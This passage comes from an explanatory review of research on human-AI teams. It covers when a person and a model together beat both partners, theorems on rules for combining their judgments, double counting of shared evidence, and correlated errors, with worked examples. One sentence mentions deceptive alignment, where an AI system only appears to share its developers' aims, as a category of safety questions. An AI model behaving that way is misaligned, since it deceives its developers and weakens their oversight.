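| Example | Type | Doctor's error | Model's error | Weight on doctor | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1 | Second | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
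| 1 | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.79** |
| 2 | First | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | Second | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.53** |
| 3 | First | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 3 | Second | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.45** |

In the first example, doctors trust themselves on the type where the model is better and trust the model on the other, so the team does worse than either partner. In the second, they rely more on whichever is better for each type but still score below the model. Compared with the model alone, they gain 0.056 on the second type and lose 0.081 on the first. Ignoring the model entirely on the second type would raise the gain to only 0.075, so to match the model the doctors would also have to defer to it more on the first.

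The third example keeps the weights of the second but gives each partner more pronounced strengths. The team now gains 0.169 on the second type and loses 0.119 on the first, finishing 0.05 ahead of the model. The second example matches the usual ordering in experiments and shows that people working with a model can score below it even when they trust themselves more on the right cases.

Donahue and colleagues prove that a team cannot beat both partners under any of these conditions:

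- The person's error and the model's error are each the same on every type.
- One partner is at least as good as the other on every type.
- The weight is the same on every type.
- The team's error is a convex function of the two partners' errors, meaning that averaging two types' errors and then applying the function never gives a higher result than applying it to each type and averaging. Fixed weights are one example.

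The same type may be harder for both partners. In another example, the person's errors are 1.48 and 0.02 and the model's are 0.53 and 0.47. With the same weights, the team's average error is again 0.45. The team's result depends on how much the difference between the partners' errors varies from one type to another.

Donahue and colleagues prove that when a combination beats both the person and the model overall, it does no better than the person alone on at least one type of case. In the third example, the error on the second type rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If cases of that type came mostly from one group of patients, that group would be worse off even though the average error had fallen.

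### Why a random split leaves few such types

A random split gives the training and test sets the same mix of cases, so a flexible model has trained on many examples of any common type that the recorded features can identify. A person can still do better on rare types, on patterns too complex for the model, or when they know something the data doesn't include. But a stronger model learns more of the rare and complex patterns, and in most experiments people have no information beyond what the model has.

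The recidivism data show how little room a team can have to improve on the model. Suppose the older and younger defendants in ICPSR are two types of equal size. People alone were 7.5 points less accurate than the model on older defendants, the age group it was trained on, and 0.9 points more accurate on younger ones. By the formula above, a team outperforms the model only if the person's weight on older defendants is less than 12 percent of the weight on younger ones (0.9 ÷ 7.5). A test on older defendants alone would leave out the type on which people were more accurate, although they might also be more accurate on some smaller types within the older group.

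Combining judgments could help more on some tasks. In the safety-related judgments described earlier, Shi and colleagues found that people were right and the model wrong on a relatively large share of questions about deceptive alignment, where an AI system only appears to share its developers' aims. The reverse was true for a large share of questions about bias and fairness. Because a question's subject is known before anyone answers it, these categories would be easier to use in deciding whose answer to accept than categories defined by hidden errors.

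### When the team's error is not in between

The results depend on the assumption that, on each type of question, the team's error rate lies between the person's and the model's. The LSAT questions fit this assumption, because advice moved people's error rate toward the model's both where the model was right and where it was wrong. People's own judgment had more weight where the model was wrong than where it was right, which put the team ahead.

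The assumption can fail for numerical estimates. If a house is worth $300,000, a person's estimate of $330,000 and a model's estimate of $280,000 average to $305,000, which is off by $5,000. A fixed-weight average can therefore be more accurate than either estimate when one is too high and the other too low. In the house-price experiment described earlier, however, the team's average error was still between those of the person alone and the model alone.

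Ferrario and colleagues point out that a team choosing among several options may also pick one that neither partner proposed. This may be how people talking with GPT-4o improved on questions the model could not solve alone.

### No combining rule is safe on every set of cases

The weights in these examples suit particular types of case, but a hospital may not know what those types are. It could instead ask the doctor and the model for a probability each, then average the two or follow whichever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any such rule can be less accurate than both the doctor and the model.

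Peng and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions on which each partner gives a calibrated probability of "yes". A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a final answer. They prove that unless the rule in effect always follows the same partner, it will score below both partners on some set of cases.

The following example, built with the method in their proof, has 24 cases.

| Cases | Right answer | Person's probability of yes | Model's probability of yes | Average |
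|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | No | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 7 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Suppose a person and a model are both perfectly calibrated. The person gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on ten cases, and seven of them are "yes". The person also gives 0.4 on five cases, two of which are "yes", and 1.0 on nine cases, all of which are "yes". The model has the same record on different cases. If each partner answers "yes" whenever its probability is above one half, each alone gets 19 of the 24 right.

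The average is above one half on every case, so the averaging rule always answers "yes" and gets 18 right. Following the more confident partner gives the same answers, because 0.7 is further from one half than 0.4 is. Both rules fail on the six cases where one partner gives 0.7 and the other 0.4, because the correct answer on those cases is always "no". This cannot be seen from either partner's calibration, because a calibrated 0.7 is right on average over all the cases where the person gives it, but not necessarily over those where the model gives 0.4.

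Peng and colleagues use the same construction in the general proof. If a rule sometimes departs from the person's answer and sometimes from the model's, they build one set of cases where departing from the person is a mistake and another where departing from the model is. On the two sets combined, the rule scores lower than either the person or the model alone.

The theorem does not apply to choosing a partner by coin toss, which is safe but cannot beat the better partner. It also does not apply when the score is squared error instead of the number of right answers, in which case averaging is safe. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two possible answers, such as the LSAT questions.

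The result also concerns the worst case, so a rule may still do well on a particular task. Following the model only when it was confident, for example, would probably have worked on beer reviews. Success isn't guaranteed, because the theorem allows any relationship between the partners' errors and the rule is chosen without knowing that relationship. Participants in most experiments were in a similar position, since they saw advice without first learning when it tended to be wrong. Unlike a fixed rule, though, they also saw the case itself and could use details that two probabilities leave out.

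### Certainty, and data on joint errors

The theorem has one exception. When a calibrated partner gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, that partner is always right, whatever probability the other gives. A team can therefore follow the model by default and let the person override it only when the person is certain. Someone who knows about Professor Glotz's broken leg is nearly that certain.

High confidence is not enough to make following the more confident partner reliable. Suppose the model gives 95 percent confidence on 100 cases and is right on 95 of them. The person might disagree on only six, including all five of the model's mistakes. If the person is less confident than the model on those six, following the more confident partner gives the wrong answer on five of them. The exception also requires people to be right every time they feel certain. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens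 of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that people are typically poor at giving calibrated confidence.

According to Peng and colleagues, collaboration succeeds in other settings when the partners' errors are independent or when there is data linking combinations of their answers to the right answers. In the example with 24 cases, such data would show that 0.7 from one partner and 0.4 from the other always means "no". A rule that used this would get all 24 right.

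Real data are less clear-cut, and Shi and colleagues' routing rules gained nothing on average even with data of this kind. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a routing rule makes the fewest possible errors only if the information it uses separates the cases where the person is more likely to be right from those where the model is. A rule based only on both partners' overall accuracy, or their accuracy on broad groups of cases, may be unable to do this.

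The difficulty is greatest when the person has private information. Suppose a model is right about 80 percent of patients with a certain medical record. A doctor has learned something decisive from half of these patients and is always right about them, but is right about only 40 percent of the others. The doctor's average is 70 percent, so a routing rule based only on the record would use the model's answer for every patient and score 80 percent. If the doctor decided the cases with the extra information and accepted the model's answer for the rest, they would score 90 percent. In such cases, the person can judge better than the routing rule when to override the model.

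Collina, Gupta and colleagues (*Collaborative Prediction*, 2025) prove a more positive result for partners who exchange predictions several times on each case and then learn the right answer. Over many cases, their final predictions can be as accurate as the best from a chosen class of prediction rules that use both partners' information, even though neither partner reveals what it knows. For this to hold, each partner must learn to correct the errors associated with each combination of its own prediction and the other's last one.

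The result also requires that whenever the combined information is useful, at least one partner's information is useful alone. Collina and colleagues give an example where neither partner's is. Two people each see a different coin, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one coin shows heads. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of "yes" at 50 percent, so both people say 50 percent however long they exchange estimates, although telling each other what their coins show would settle the question. Most experiments are even further from meeting the result's conditions, because participants get one piece of advice per case and no feedback on whether it was right.

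### Shared information and double counting

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* examines how a particular mistake affects the team, rather than looking for a rule that is safe on every set of cases. The mistake is to treat the model's advice as separate evidence when it partly repeats what the person already knows. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made this mistake.

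The paper gives an example of how valuable separate evidence can be. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a model each flag 70 percent of sick patients and 1 percent of healthy ones. If only one of them has assessed a patient, a flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1 percent. The doctor and the model might each advise against treatment on their own evidence, while the combined evidence favors it. If both flags came from the same misleading shadow on a scan, the second would add little.

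In the general analysis, the person and the model estimate an unknown number, and the score is the expected squared error. Each averages clues from a common pool. The more clues an estimate uses, the greater its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The overlap *λ* is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. With *B* for the precision of background knowledge, *P* for the person's evidence and *M* for the model's, the expected errors are:

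- person alone = 1 / (*B* + *P*)
- model alone = 1 / (*B* + *M*)
- person with the model = 1 / *T* + 2*λM* / *T*², where *T* = *B* + *P* + *M*

The last formula describes a person who knows how precise each source is but ignores the overlap. Its first term is the error if all the clues were separate, and its second term is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the three errors gives the two thresholds of model strength. Advice helps the person when:

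- *M* > (*B* + *P*) × (2*λ* − 1)

The model does better without the person when:

- *M* > [*P* − 2*λB* + √((*P* − 2*λB*)² + 8*λP*(*B* + *P*))] / 4*λ*

If less than half of the model's information is already familiar to the person, the first threshold is below zero and even a weak model helps. With more overlap, the model's advice does harm until the model passes this threshold. The second threshold falls as overlap grows. The table gives the range, calculated from the formulas, in which the team beats both partners when *B* and *P* are both 1.

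| Overlap | Advice starts to help at | Model does better alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Any strength | 2.56 |
| 0.45 | Any strength | 1.55 |
| 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 or more | Team never beats both | 1.00 |

A person who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than the model alone or than they would without its advice. With an overlap of 0.45 and a model strength of 2, for example, the model alone has an expected error of 0.333. A person who allows for the overlap does slightly better, at 0.331, while one who double-counts it does worse, at 0.363. The paper suggests training models to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

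The paper argues that the overlap between human and model evidence stays roughly the same as models improve, because a model that draws more clues from the same sources picks up those familiar and unfamiliar to people in constant proportions. If so, models eventually become good enough that a person who counts the shared clues twice can't improve on their judgments. New kinds of data could change the overlap, and so could people learning to look for different evidence.

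Automatic rules can also double-count information that the person and the model share. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a method that updates the model's probabilities using the person's answer, assuming that the two are independent once the true answer is known. In a test on 28,997 photograph classifications made by 145 people, improving the model's calibration did not improve the combination, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions. In a second test, a simulated person used only a patient's age, sex and the location of a skin lesion, while the model used the image. The best-calibrated model gave the best combination in that test.

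The radiologists' double counting supports the paper's main assumption, but they also gave the model only about a quarter of the proper weight. The formulas assume full weight, so the thresholds do not apply directly to the radiologists. The formulas fit the hotel reviews even less well. Readers knew few of the classifier's word patterns, so the overlap was probably low, and the formulas predict that a team with no overlap always wins. People nevertheless scored at least 12 points below the classifier, because they gave too much weight to judgments that were close to guesses. Double counting is therefore only one reason a team can fall short. Until researchers measure the overlap in real tasks, the thresholds cannot predict which teams will win.

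### Correlated errors

People often don't know how good a model is at a new task, let alone how much its knowledge overlaps with their own. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can still be sure that using the model is better than ignoring it. Meeting that condition would guarantee augmentation, but not that the team beats the model alone.

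One example is a scientist choosing which experiments to run. The scientist can easily collect a model's forecasts and compare them with their own, but must run the experiments to learn the actual results. Before then, the scientist knows how the two sets of forecasts are related, but not how closely the model's forecasts follow the results.

Byun and Wilder prove that a person is guaranteed to be able to reduce their squared error using a model's predictions if those predictions have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and the model's errors are not positively correlated with the person's. The person can do this by adjusting their estimate by a small multiple of the part of the model's prediction that their own does not explain. If the errors are positively correlated, this adjustment may move the estimate in the wrong direction.

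A small positive correlation is still acceptable if:

- shared error < minimum link to the truth × person's noise share

Suppose the smallest plausible covariance between the model's predictions and the truth is 0.5, and 40 percent of the variance in the person's predictions is unrelated to the truth. For the person to be sure of benefiting from the model, the largest plausible covariance between their errors and the model's must be below 0.2. This limit is lower for a more accurate person, because less of the variance in their predictions is unrelated to the truth. If the person knew exactly how the model's predictions related to the truth, they could benefit from any information their own predictions lacked, even if the two sets of errors were positively correlated.

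Byun and Wilder tested the correlation on 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and on forecasts of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini for the model's forecasts and also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors differ from people's, including a contrarian one. The table gives average squared errors, so lower is better. The human forecasts are adjusted to fit the outcomes as well as possible.

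| Data and prompt | Correlation of errors | Model alone | Adjusted human forecasts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

The errors were positively correlated on both datasets with the ordinary prompt. The correlation was negative only with the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments, and that prompt reduced the error of the adjusted human forecasts by about 6 percent. On ForecastBench, the model barely reduced the error.

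The correlation of 0.963 probably exaggerates how similar the judgments were. If an event happens, a person who gave it 60 percent and a model that gave it 50 percent were both too low, and if it does not happen, both were too high. Errors measured as the difference between forecast and outcome can therefore be highly correlated even if the forecasts themselves are unrelated. The unadjusted human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, whereas answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25, so they are not typical of good forecasters.

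Positive correlation also appeared in Shi and colleagues' safety-related judgments and among the tie-breakers in the previous section. But Byun and Wilder's tests provide little evidence about people working with a stronger model, because only the human forecasts were adjusted to fit the outcomes, and after that adjustment they were more accurate than the model's on both datasets.

The survey experiments suggest that the most accurate model does not always produce the best forecasts when combined with human judgments. The contrarian prompt gave the model's worst forecasts but the best combined ones. A prompt to depart from its first line of reasoning gave the model's best forecasts, with an error of 0.0185, but the combined error was 0.00519, slightly worse than with the ordinary prompt. With only 43 experiments and such small differences, chance may explain part of this ranking.
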